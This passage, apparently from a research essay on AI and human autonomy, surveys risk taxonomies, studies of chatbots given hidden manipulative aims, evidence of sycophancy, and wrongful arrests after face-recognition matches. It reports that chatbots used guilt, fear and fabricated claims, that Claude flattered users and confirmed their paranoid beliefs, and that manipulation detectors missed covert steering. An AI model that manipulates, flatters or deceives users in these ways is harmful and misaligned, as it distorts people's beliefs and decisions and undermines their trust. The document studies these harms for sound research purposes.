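Rubel and colleagues also hold that a system can wrong people without deceiving, coercing or manipulating them, and without obviously reducing their substantive independence. Their examples are algorithms that evaluate schoolteachers and tools that assess the risk criminal defendants pose. They argue that respect for autonomy gives people a claim to live only under social systems they could reasonably endorse.

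### Autonomy in lists of AI risks

Groups that classify AI risks have to cover many harms besides those to autonomy, and they often organise them by cause. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had guidance from more than 100 experts, and Prunkl was one of its two lead writers. It has chapters on malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its section on human autonomy covers competence as well as authenticity and agency. The report puts that section under systemic risks, beside effects on the labour market, and puts influence and manipulation under malicious use, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons.

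That arrangement suits a government trying to stop people from misusing AI. It works less well for cases such as YouTube's recommendations, where the company did not set out to manipulate viewers and the system did not malfunction in the ordinary sense. Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks from general-purpose AI, dropping subjects such as bias and privacy that the 2025 edition covered. The 2026 edition therefore excludes a specialised program that unfairly refuses loans, although this is one of the clearest examples of a constraint on autonomy.

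The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database by Peter Slattery and colleagues, sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories. Only one, "Loss of human agency and autonomy," has autonomy in its name. It covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. Possible results include feelings of disempowerment, an inability to shape a fulfilling life, and weaker mental abilities, so the category covers loss of competence as well as loss of control.

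The repository places most manipulation outside its "autonomy" category, in separate categories for false information, for fraud and targeted manipulation, and for disinformation and surveillance. The definitions of false information and overreliance both mention damage to autonomy, while unfair discrimination has its own category. Slattery and colleagues assigned each risk to the most relevant category, so someone who counts only the entries under "autonomy" will miss many harms to autonomy.

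Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate these categories in three rounds in late 2025. Of these experts, 127 reported expertise in loss of agency and autonomy. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic steps to reduce it.

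These figures do not show how bad the experts thought losing autonomy would be in itself. The scale described ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democratic norms, but autonomy was not among them. An expert would have had to rate its loss as another kind of harm, perhaps to civil rights or privacy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with the welfare of AI systems and suggest that the scale may not capture everything the experts cared about. For example, overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth in severity. The categories also make it impossible to compare the total severity of manipulation with that of constraint.

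*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by people working at Google, starts from persuasion and treats harm to autonomy as one of its possible results. It uses "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. It defines AI output as manipulative if the output is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to degrade their decision-making. An investigator can apply this definition to a chatbot without deciding whether the chatbot intended anything. An earlier definition of manipulation by Daniel Susser, one of the co-authors, required intention.

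El-Sayed and colleagues separate harms caused by the process of persuasion from harms caused by its outcome. Manipulation harms autonomy through its process, even if the person ends up better off. Rational persuasion does not, though its outcome can be bad. For example, an AI system may give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and they may develop an eating disorder. El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harms partly because outcomes vary much from person to person. A chatbot that encourages calorie counting may help one user and endanger another who is underweight.

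However, autonomy also appears in their list of outcome harms. Their example is an AI system that manipulates people into relying on it for choices about work and relationships, until they lose the skill or inclination to make such choices themselves. The autonomy label therefore covers both a distorted decision and a later loss of competence. The team calls it economic harm if persuasion leaves someone with less access to money. They set coercion aside because in 2024 they considered AI's coercive abilities largely hypothetical.

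*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) provides a template for arguing that a system, such as a city's driverless taxi service, is ethically acceptable. It groups human control, self-determination, consent, dignity, empowerment and liberty under a single principle, respect for human autonomy. This breadth is convenient for a general checklist, but a team could show that passengers can stop the taxi and forget to ask whether the booking app manipulates them.

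| Framework | Separates | Merges | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prunkl, 2024 | Internal and external conditions; AI as tool and as agent | Competence and authenticity, as internal conditions | A full account of status and self-authorisation |
| Mackenzie | Seven conditions in three dimensions | Manipulation and coercion, as losses of freedom | A test of whether a single decision fits the person's identity |
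| Rubel and colleagues | Procedural and substantive independence | Poor information and other poor circumstances | A strict requirement of authenticity |
| Bengio and colleagues | Manipulation and other risks to autonomy | Authenticity, agency and competence, in one section | Bias and privacy |
| MIT repository | Discrimination, false information, targeted manipulation and overreliance | Lost control and lost competence | A single category for manipulation |
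| El-Sayed and colleagues | Harm from the process and from the outcome of persuasion | Distorted decisions and lost skills, as autonomy harm | Coercion, and constraints that involve no persuasion |

### Four harms in six schemes

Four hypothetical cases illustrate these differences. In the first, a chatbot plays on a customer's fear of debt to sell her an expensive loan. In the second, a biased scoring program refuses a loan to someone who could repay it. In the third, a man has let an AI assistant manage his money for years and can no longer make a budget. In the fourth, doctors follow a program's treatment plan without asking the patient, who would have agreed to it.

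| Framework | Expensive loan | Biased refusal | Lost budgeting skill | Patient not asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prunkl, 2024 | Authenticity | Agency (opportunity) | Internal dimension (competency) | Status |
| Mackenzie | Self-determination, and perhaps self-governance | Self-determination | Self-governance | Self-authorisation |
| Rubel and colleagues | Procedural independence | Substantive independence | Procedural independence | Autonomy as a right to make one's own decisions |
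| Bengio and colleagues | Influence and manipulation | Outside the scope | Risks to human autonomy | Risks to human autonomy, if anywhere |
| MIT repository | Fraud and targeted manipulation | Unfair discrimination | Loss of agency and autonomy, or overreliance | Loss of agency and autonomy |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Process harm to autonomy, with economic harm as an outcome | Outside the scope | Autonomy harm, if persuasion caused it | Outside the scope |

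The philosophers' frameworks all allow the biased refusal to count as a harm to autonomy, but none of the three risk classifications does. Calling it discrimination is reasonable and may well be the quickest way to a remedy. But a policymaker who relied on those classifications to find threats to autonomy would read a lot about manipulation and dependence, and much less about AI systems that deny people opportunities.

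### Whether two categories are enough

Prunkl writes that autonomy has at least two dimensions, so the framework could include a third. Competence is an obvious candidate, because Prunkl has placed it under both dimensions and the 2026 safety report lists it separately. The cases of the teacher evaluations and the unconsulted patient suggest two more.

Rubel and colleagues' test of reasonable endorsement is probably better as a standard than as a third kind of harm. A teacher who loses her job because of an algorithm's score has lost an opportunity, which Prunkl can already classify under agency. This classification does not settle whether the dismissal was justified, but asking whether teachers could reasonably endorse the system helps to answer that. The same test could apply to manipulation, because few people could reasonably endorse a system built to exploit their weaknesses.

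The patient's case better supports a third category. Nobody distorted her beliefs or values, and she received the treatment she would have chosen, so the outcome was no worse for her. Her complaint is that the doctors acted as if the decision were not hers, which is closer to the insult that Raz saw in coercion than to a harm to agency. The doctors arguably did harm her agency by taking away her option to refuse, but she had no wish to refuse.

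The difference matters in practice if she comes to share their attitude. Suppose that after several such visits she stops expressing a view because she assumes that the program's judgement counts instead of hers. Better information about the treatments, or a longer list of them, would not necessarily change this. She needs doctors who ask what she wants and take the answer seriously.

There are good reasons for caution about adopting all of Mackenzie's third dimension. People lack self-respect for many reasons, so it would be difficult to show that a particular AI system was responsible. A regulator who made self-respect a condition of autonomy might also start judging whether people had the right attitude to themselves. These objections are much weaker against the narrower requirement that other people recognise a person's authority over their own decisions. A hospital could check whether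 its doctors had consulted the patient before following the program, without having to measure her self-respect.

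## How AI distorts beliefs and motives

Researchers usually study AI manipulation by giving a chatbot a secret goal and measuring whether people move towards it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), using the Gemini 3 Pro model and 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

They define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and deception as the special case of deliberately causing false beliefs. Coercion forcibly restricts what the person can decide, while nudging changes how the choices are arranged. Nudging is hard to place in the model of choice, where manipulation changes beliefs *B* or preferences *V* and constraint changes the options or their costs. An employer who enrols workers in a pension unless they opt out leaves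 them every option, but makes opting out slightly more trouble and counts on many workers not to think about it.

### Hidden aims

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, covering public policy, investing and health supplements in each country. Participants first gave their view, for example by rating a policy from 0 to 100, and then exchanged at least five messages with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift that view in one direction. For some participants, the researchers told the chatbot to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt and false promises. For others, the researchers gave it only the goal and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead. Everyone then gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or staking part of a small bonus on their investment plan.

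The chatbot had its largest effects in investing. Among people whose first choice of fund went against the chatbot's goal, 65% switched after talking to the version told to manipulate, 62% after talking to the version given only the goal, and 35% after reading the cards. The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of each outcome with the odds among the card readers, so 1 means no difference. The first figure in each pair is for the chatbot told to manipulate.

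| Outcome | Public policy | Investing | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Held the same view much more strongly | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Several of the ratios for actions are too close to 1 to rule out chance, but people who had talked to the chatbot were clearly more likely to sign petitions and to invest their bonus. In health, the chatbot given only the goal did worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's built-in safeguards on health made it repetitive, and that the cards, which they presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually convincing. Results also differed between countries, especially between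 India and the other two.

In the policy conversations, the chatbot instructed to manipulate people used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the chatbot without those instructions. Surprisingly, the two did not differ significantly in how many people they won over. The percentages are approximate because another language model identified the tactics. It was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of mostly difficult ones.

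Most of the effect therefore probably came from something the two chatbots had in common, such as one-sided argument or conversation itself. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking to the chatbot may have helped people engage with the technical details of the investment task. Nobody in the control group talked to an honest chatbot, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of manipulation from the ordinary benefits of conversation. For this reason, the researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and do not claim that everyone who changed their mind was manipulated.

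In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) gave their control groups a chatbot too. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, who asked OpenAI's GPT-4o everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In some groups the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as selling something, collecting personal data or making the user dependent on it. In others it used the same kinds of manipulative tactics for a beneficial aim, or had no hidden aim. Participants rated a statement related to the aim, for instance that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high, before and after the conversation.

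A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move towards the belief that served it (odds ratio 2.01). Shen and colleagues also report that beliefs moved by about 16 points out of 100 on average. This figure doesn't measure how far manipulation moved people, because it pools all the groups, including the controls, and counts movement in either direction.

They then ran several existing tools for detecting manipulation on the same conversations. The tools' scores were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved, except for a general persuasiveness rating, which correlated weakly (0.14). This fits the DeepMind result. A company could remove every recognisable manipulative phrase from its chatbot's replies and still steer its users.

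A hidden aim mainly changes what people believe about their adviser. A borrower who thinks an assistant is working for her gives its recommendations more weight than a salesman's, so its advice changes her beliefs *B* about each loan more than it should. The assistant does not need psychological tricks to do this. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which a chatbot with only a hidden aim influenced people's decisions nearly as much as one that also used explicit psychological strategies.

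### False and selective information

False information changes *B* directly. The largest body of evidence on this comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers, some from the British government's AI Security Institute, had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

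The most effective of eight strategies was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

The same strategy made the models less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. They estimated that an AI system combining all the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points. They also estimated that about 30% of the system's claims would be inaccurate.

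However, the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. In one test, when the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The amount of evidence may have impressed people, since they couldn't check 25 claims during a short chat.

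True claims can also mislead. If an assistant told the borrower about every drawback of loan A and none of loan B's, she would undervalue A without hearing anything false. Barristers and election campaigners also argue for one side, but their audience knows that and can discount what they hear. Selective information is therefore most troubling when the speaker's aim is hidden, because the listener has no reason to look for the other side.

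One month after talking to GPT-4o about politics, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change. Effects on this scale are less certain outside an experiment, because Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and doubt whether many people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot.

### Flattery

AI researchers use "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them excessively. A sycophantic chatbot confirms what someone already believes, often about themselves. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51%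 of them on average.

Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a sycophantic version and half to one that did not flatter them. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted it more, rated its answers as better, and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science*, reporting three experiments with 2,405 participants and the same general result.

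Both chatbots in the experiment influenced people, so some of the gap between their effects could have arisen because the one that did not flatter people made them doubt themselves. The researchers also could not establish who was at fault in 800 private quarrels, so some participants may have been right to think better of themselves. The result is still worrying, because the sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's behaviour about as often as commercial models do and would presumably have encouraged them whether they were right or wrong.

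Flattery works partly by leaving things out. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. It changed the user's belief about who was to blame, and may also have changed how much weight the user gave to the other person's feelings, which is part of *V*.

Flattery also appears to be the main way that chatbots distort beliefs in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Claude is made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain both worked. The team checked whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of all the conversations, or about one in 1,300. Flattering confirmation was the most common cause,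 and fabrication was rare. In some cases a user suspected that relatives or government agents were following them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

About 0.048% of all the conversations showed signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. These rates are rough because Claude models also did the classifying. The team reports that over 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. At 100 million conversations a day, even 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

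In these cases, the user usually brought the belief, asked Claude to confirm it, and then built on the answer. Presumably no one at Anthropic wanted this result, but developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and users rated conversations that could distort their beliefs higher than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged such replies. A definition of manipulation that requires a plan to manipulate would exclude most of these cases, although the effect on the user's beliefs could be just as serious.

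### Appeals to emotion

An appeal to emotion mainly changes *V*. For example, a companion chatbot might make its user feel guilty about leaving without telling them anything false. Facebook's 2014 experiment with the mood of people's news feeds is the best-known early study of emotional influence online, but it measured the mood of users' later posts, not their decisions.

DeepMind's experiments tested this more directly. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on another group were among the most common tactics in the chatbot's replies. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's goal in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it attacked another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media.

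The chatbot may have used fear because someone was already resisting, so this finding does not show that frightening people makes them harder to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues also looked at many combinations of tactics and outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a few of the links may be due to chance. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, though, two techniques that campaigners use to engage people's values and personal experience also did worse than a plain instruction to persuade.

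For now, facts and evidence appear to persuade people better than emotional appeals, at least in short conversations with strangers about policies and imaginary funds. The experiments are much less informative about people in distress, because it would be unethical to frighten participants about their debts to test what they would sign.

### Personal weaknesses

The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems can persuade people more effectively by tailoring arguments to them, as many people fear. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and sometimes also details such as age, gender and party. This personalisation added only 0.43 points to the effect on opinion, and no more than one point under any method. But Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles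 were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

Personalisation is also different from exploiting a weakness. A chatbot that knows a voter's age and party can choose more relevant arguments, as a good teacher would. It exploits a weakness only if it uses something that makes the person reason badly, such as a borrower's confusion about compound interest or her fear of debt. Exploiting the confusion would change her beliefs about what a loan costs, and exploiting the fear would change the importance she gives to each monthly payment. Targeting therefore has no single place in the model of choice. It determines who receives an influence and which part of their decision it affects.

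Sharma and colleagues found signs in about one conversation in 300 that the user was already severely vulnerable, such as being in an acute crisis with little support from other people. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had the potential to distort their beliefs, judgements or actions, and the more often there were signs that it had. Nobody had targeted these users, and the figures can't show that vulnerability caused the distortion. They do suggest that an average effect across a large sample, like Hackenburg and colleagues' 0.43 points, could hide a much larger effect on a few people.

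### Changed beliefs and Christman's reflection test

Someone whose support for a policy moves from 30 to 70 after talking to a chatbot may have been manipulated, or may have learned something. About four-fifths of the claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were accurate, so many participants probably heard good arguments that were new to them. The changes in belief and behaviour measured in the experiments therefore do not establish a harm to authenticity.

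By the standard that Prunkl takes from John Christman, AI distorts people's beliefs or motives only if they would disown the new belief or motive on reflection. In *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), Klenk and Hancock summarise Christman's 1991 account as the ability to evaluate one's motives in the light of everything else one believes and desires, and to adjust them accordingly. Indoctrinated people fail this test because indoctrination prevents them from evaluating the doctrine. The test also covers a motive's history, so the person has to know how she came to have the motive when she reflects on it. The motive passes if she would not reject it as foreign to her, even if she did not choose it and is not proud of it.

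Suppose an assistant has talked the borrower into worrying about monthly repayments. To apply the test, someone would show her the old conversations and the lender's instructions to the assistant, and let her think them over away from the assistant. She might say that the assistant had taught her to be careful, or that the worry was never really hers and she wished she had taken the cheaper loan.

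A study could do this with many people at once:

1. Assign people at random to a chatbot with a hidden aim or to one that openly argues for the same conclusion.
2. Record what they believe afterwards and let them make a real choice.
3. Some days later, show them their chatbot's instructions, their own conversation, and information from an independent source.
4. Ask whether they still hold the belief and whether they accept how they came to it, and let them reverse their choice at no cost.

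Suppose 200 people in each group changed their minds, and 80 of those exposed to the hidden aim later disowned the change, compared with 30 of those who heard the open argument. The 30 give an idea of how many people have second thoughts about any decision. The difference of 50 would be evidence that the hidden aim had produced beliefs people reject on reflection. An experiment that stopped at step 2 would have counted the 80 in the same way as the 120 who did not disown the change.

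Such a study would have its own problems. People like to defend what they have already chosen, which would make manipulation look rarer than it is, but telling them that a chatbot had a secret plan for them would tend to make them object, which could make it look more common. The two answers in step 4 could also conflict, as when someone resents having been tricked into saving money but is glad to have saved it. The researchers would have to report both answers, because that person has rejected the influence but kept the motive.

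Existing experiments have come close to testing whether people keep their new beliefs after learning how they were influenced. Shen and colleagues revealed the hidden aim at the end and asked participants whether it was morally wrong, but not whether they still held their new beliefs. DeepMind's team explained the experiment to everyone with a video and a quiz, and could then have asked for their ratings again. Hackenburg and colleagues did return to people after a month, but a second rating cannot show whether an opinion lasted because the person had good reasons for it or because they never found out what was wrong with it.

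Sharma and colleagues found that some users had applied something like the test to themselves. These users regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Their beliefs and values may have been intact all along, even though the message didn't express them. Signs of such distorted actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations.

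By contrast, most users who had adopted a false belief went on believing it, and they tended to rate those conversations highly. A company that relied on complaints or ratings to find manipulation would learn about the clumsy love letters but miss the conspiracy theories that users still believed. A study would therefore have to prompt people to reflect, using information from outside the chatbot, rather than just wait for them to express regret.

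### Whether manipulation must be hidden

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, but Michael Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that it is only sometimes hidden. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York, so he keeps telling her how frightened he and her mother will be. Janice can see what he is doing, but she eventually feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Klenk also imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing, who knows why she sees more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had not planned to have children, but the advertisements begin to make her doubt that.

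Klenk also argues, without relying on these examples, that manipulation need not be hidden. If it had to be, a car salesman's flattery would not be manipulation when the customer saw through it. Whether the salesman manipulates people would then depend on how alert or lucky his customers are, and those who failed to notice might seem partly to blame. Governments might also conclude they should educate the public and leave the salesman alone.

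Defenders of the hidden-influence view could reply that manipulation is influence someone *tries* to hide. That would account for the lucky customer, but Klenk points out that Susser and colleagues explicitly reject this version. Their idea of a manipulative practice offers another answer. The salesman's flattery would still be a manipulative practice even if a customer saw through it, and a regulator could forbid it without blaming anyone who fell for it.

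Neither reply covers Janice, whose father hides nothing. One could say that he pressured her by making the trip emotionally harder, and that this is closer to a constraint. But the advertisements create no penalty for Zaire if she stays childless, and it is hard to describe their effect on her except as influencing her motives. Klenk seems to be right that manipulation is often hidden but need not be. If so, labeling a chatbot as a sales tool would help users who are misled about its purpose, but it might do little for someone in Zaire's position.

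Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is *careless* influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it will show them any reasons they have to do so. This definition suits software well. In some of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would change the person's opinion most. That procedure took no account of whether a reply gave the person a good reason, so it appears to meet Klenk's definition even when the chosen reply contained one.

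The definition is broad, however. It covers parents who distract a small child, and Klenk allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation. If it is, anyone trying to tell distorted motives from lost options would have to make that distinction within manipulation. It is more useful to ask whether a company was careless in building its system, which an investigator could answer from the company's documents without interviewing users.

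### Whether manipulation reduces autonomy

Klenk and Hancock make the more radical objection that Susser and colleagues treat manipulation as though it reduced autonomy by definition. They think many cases of manipulation may reduce autonomy, just as many bottles are plastic, but that you have to examine each case to find out.

Klenk and Hancock imagine an app called Breakthrough that helps people free themselves from social expectations. It reminds them of their goals, asks them to reflect on their motives, and suggests reasons for acting that its algorithm rates as good. Cordula uses it eagerly. She drops several old friends, whose friendship now seems merely conventional to her, and trains for a triathlon. She has thought about these changes and fully endorses them, so she appears autonomous by Christman's standard. Yet Klenk and Hancock think the app has too much power over her life and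 has manipulated her.

The example is less convincing than it first appears, because Christman's test includes the history of a motive. If Cordula learned exactly how the algorithm had led her away from her friends and still accepted it, we would have no clear reason to call this manipulation rather than very effective advice. The feeling that something has gone wrong might be a worry about how much she depends on the app. If she would instead be horrified, the app has manipulated her, but then she fails the test and is less autonomous in this part of her life.

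Klenk and Hancock also use the familiar regress argument against reflection theories. Each endorsement rests on earlier ones, and manipulation could have shaped any of them. If a theory required every endorsement to be free of manipulation, hardly anyone would count as autonomous, so any workable theory has to tolerate some manipulation of earlier endorsements. This argument is difficult to answer in principle, but researchers can at least keep the chatbot they are studying out of the reflection, even if they can't rule out the influence of parents, schools and newspapers.

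Susser and colleagues could also make the weaker claim that manipulation often reduces autonomy. Klenk and Hancock recognise this reading but doubt that Susser and colleagues meant it. The weaker claim would be enough for most practical purposes, since a regulator can restrict a practice that usually does harm without proving that it always does. But finding a manipulative technique would then not be enough to conclude that someone has lost autonomy, so Klenk and Hancock call for empirical work on when people feel that technology has compromised their autonomy.

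DeepMind's results support them on this point. In the policy conversations, far more manipulative tactics did not persuade significantly more people. Akbulut and colleagues still count each attempt as a process harm, following El-Sayed and colleagues. Someone who resists a chatbot's attempt to frighten them may well have suffered a process harm, but the attempt has not distorted their beliefs or motives.

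## How AI removes liberties and opportunities

An AI system can limit what someone is able to do even if that person has never used it or heard of it. It does this through an institution, usually in four steps:

1. The system turns data about the person into an output, such as a credit score, a face match or a fraud warning.
2. An official, or another program, treats that output as a reason to act.
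3. An option disappears or becomes more costly. A bank refuses a loan, for example, or the police make an arrest.
4. The person tries to reverse the decision, often without knowing what led to it.

None of these steps needs to change the person's beliefs or values. The borrower in the earlier example wanted loan A just as much after the scoring system withdrew it.

Whether an AI system's output does harm depends on how the institution uses it. The institution may ignore a wrong output, or do harm by using an accurate one for the wrong purpose. An investigator therefore needs to know the institution's rules as well as the system's error rate. Suppose one lender refuses everyone who scores below 600, while another sends those applications to a loan officer. Even if both buy the same scores, with the same mistakes, they could turn away very different numbers of people.

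The reason for a decision matters most when someone appeals. Suppose the borrower scores 590 because her file includes a stranger's unpaid debt. If the lender tells her this, she can send proof that the debt isn't hers. If it tells her only that she didn't meet its criteria, she may spend months paying off her credit card while the stranger's debt stays in her file. In *Safeguarding Autonomy*, Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025) regard the difficulty of contesting such results as evidence that people who build machine-learning systems have yet to take autonomy seriously. They also describe "forced over-reliance", in which people have to depend on a system because refusing would exclude them. A borrower who distrusts credit scores can't avoid them the way she could avoid a chatbot if every lender asks for one.

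### Arrests after a face match

Face recognition software compares a photograph with a database and returns the faces that look most like it. It can easily return an innocent lookalike, especially if the person in the photograph isn't in the database.

In July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, outside her home in Tennessee for bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports the account in her lawsuit. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo had used face recognition on a fake ID the thief had shown, and the software picked out Lipps's social media photo as a possible lead. She alleges that a Fargo detective then requested a warrant without investigating properly. Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota, and that her build, features and tattoos differed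 from those of the woman on the surveillance footage.

She spent about six months in jail and could not pay the $100,000 bond set in North Dakota. She went free on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. By then she had lost her home, her car and other belongings. The face match may not account for all of her time in jail, because Tennessee held her while it resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. The Fargo police at first denied wrongdoing, but Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, reports that the police chief later admitted errors in the investigation.

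A doubtful face recognition match can look like a firm identification after it passes from one office to another. In *more than a dozen wrongful arrests*, Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) describe how this happened to Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman whose case the ACLU has taken up. After someone made fraudulent withdrawals from bank branches in Maryland, an investigator at the bank's headquarters emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face recognition and sent back Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. Williams, who had never been to Maryland,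 spent six months in jail in 2021.

Eyewitnesses may not catch the mistake. The software selects people who resemble the suspect, so when police put such a person's photo among pictures of people who look less similar, a witness is likely to choose it. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed line-ups of this kind. In one, a restaurant employee picked out Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles from the crime. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), police did not tell the court that another employee had called the suspect a regular customer, or that a search of licence plate cameras had found no trace of Dillon's car nearby. The ACLU represents Dillon, so this is his side of the case.

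Like Smith's threat to climb the water tower, a false match affects people differently. It gave detectives and witnesses a false belief, while Lipps, Williams and Dillon knew they were innocent and lost their liberty anyway. For the person in jail, the harm is a constraint. Better information can still end it if it reaches someone with the power to release them. Lipps's bank records led to her release, though she already knew what they showed.

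Defendants can't easily challenge a face recognition search they don't know about. Police in Miami ran 2,500 of these searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. Fewer than 7% of the defendants learned that police had used the technology. These figures come from a *Washington Post* investigation summarised in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI.

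The same secrecy makes it hard to say how common wrongful arrests are. In June 2026, the ACLU knew of 15 in the United States. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) put the number at eight or more in January 2025. Going by Yu and Wessler's dates, 11 of the first 14 arrests had happened by then, so about three must have come to light later. The true total is probably higher than 15. But even with the true total, nobody could calculate an error rate without knowing how many searches police run and how many of the resulting arrests are sound.

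Police departments often have rules against relying on a face recognition match alone. The department in Florence, Kentucky, treated matches only as leads, yet a man who spent time in jail for another person's cheque fraud is now suing one of its detectives. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The judge held that the US Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw good reason to think that the detective, who denies wrongdoing, would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he arrived at the man's name.

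Even a successful appeal may not undo all the harm. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes a man who lost $45,000 and was temporarily ordered by a court to stay away from his daughter. A judge ordered the authorities to erase the case, but a police report remained.

### Medical care that needs approval

On January 1, 2026, Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Doctors there now need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections into the spine. Private companies review the requests, and the government invited them to use AI. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) explains that the companies earn a percentage of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. As safeguards,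 a human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

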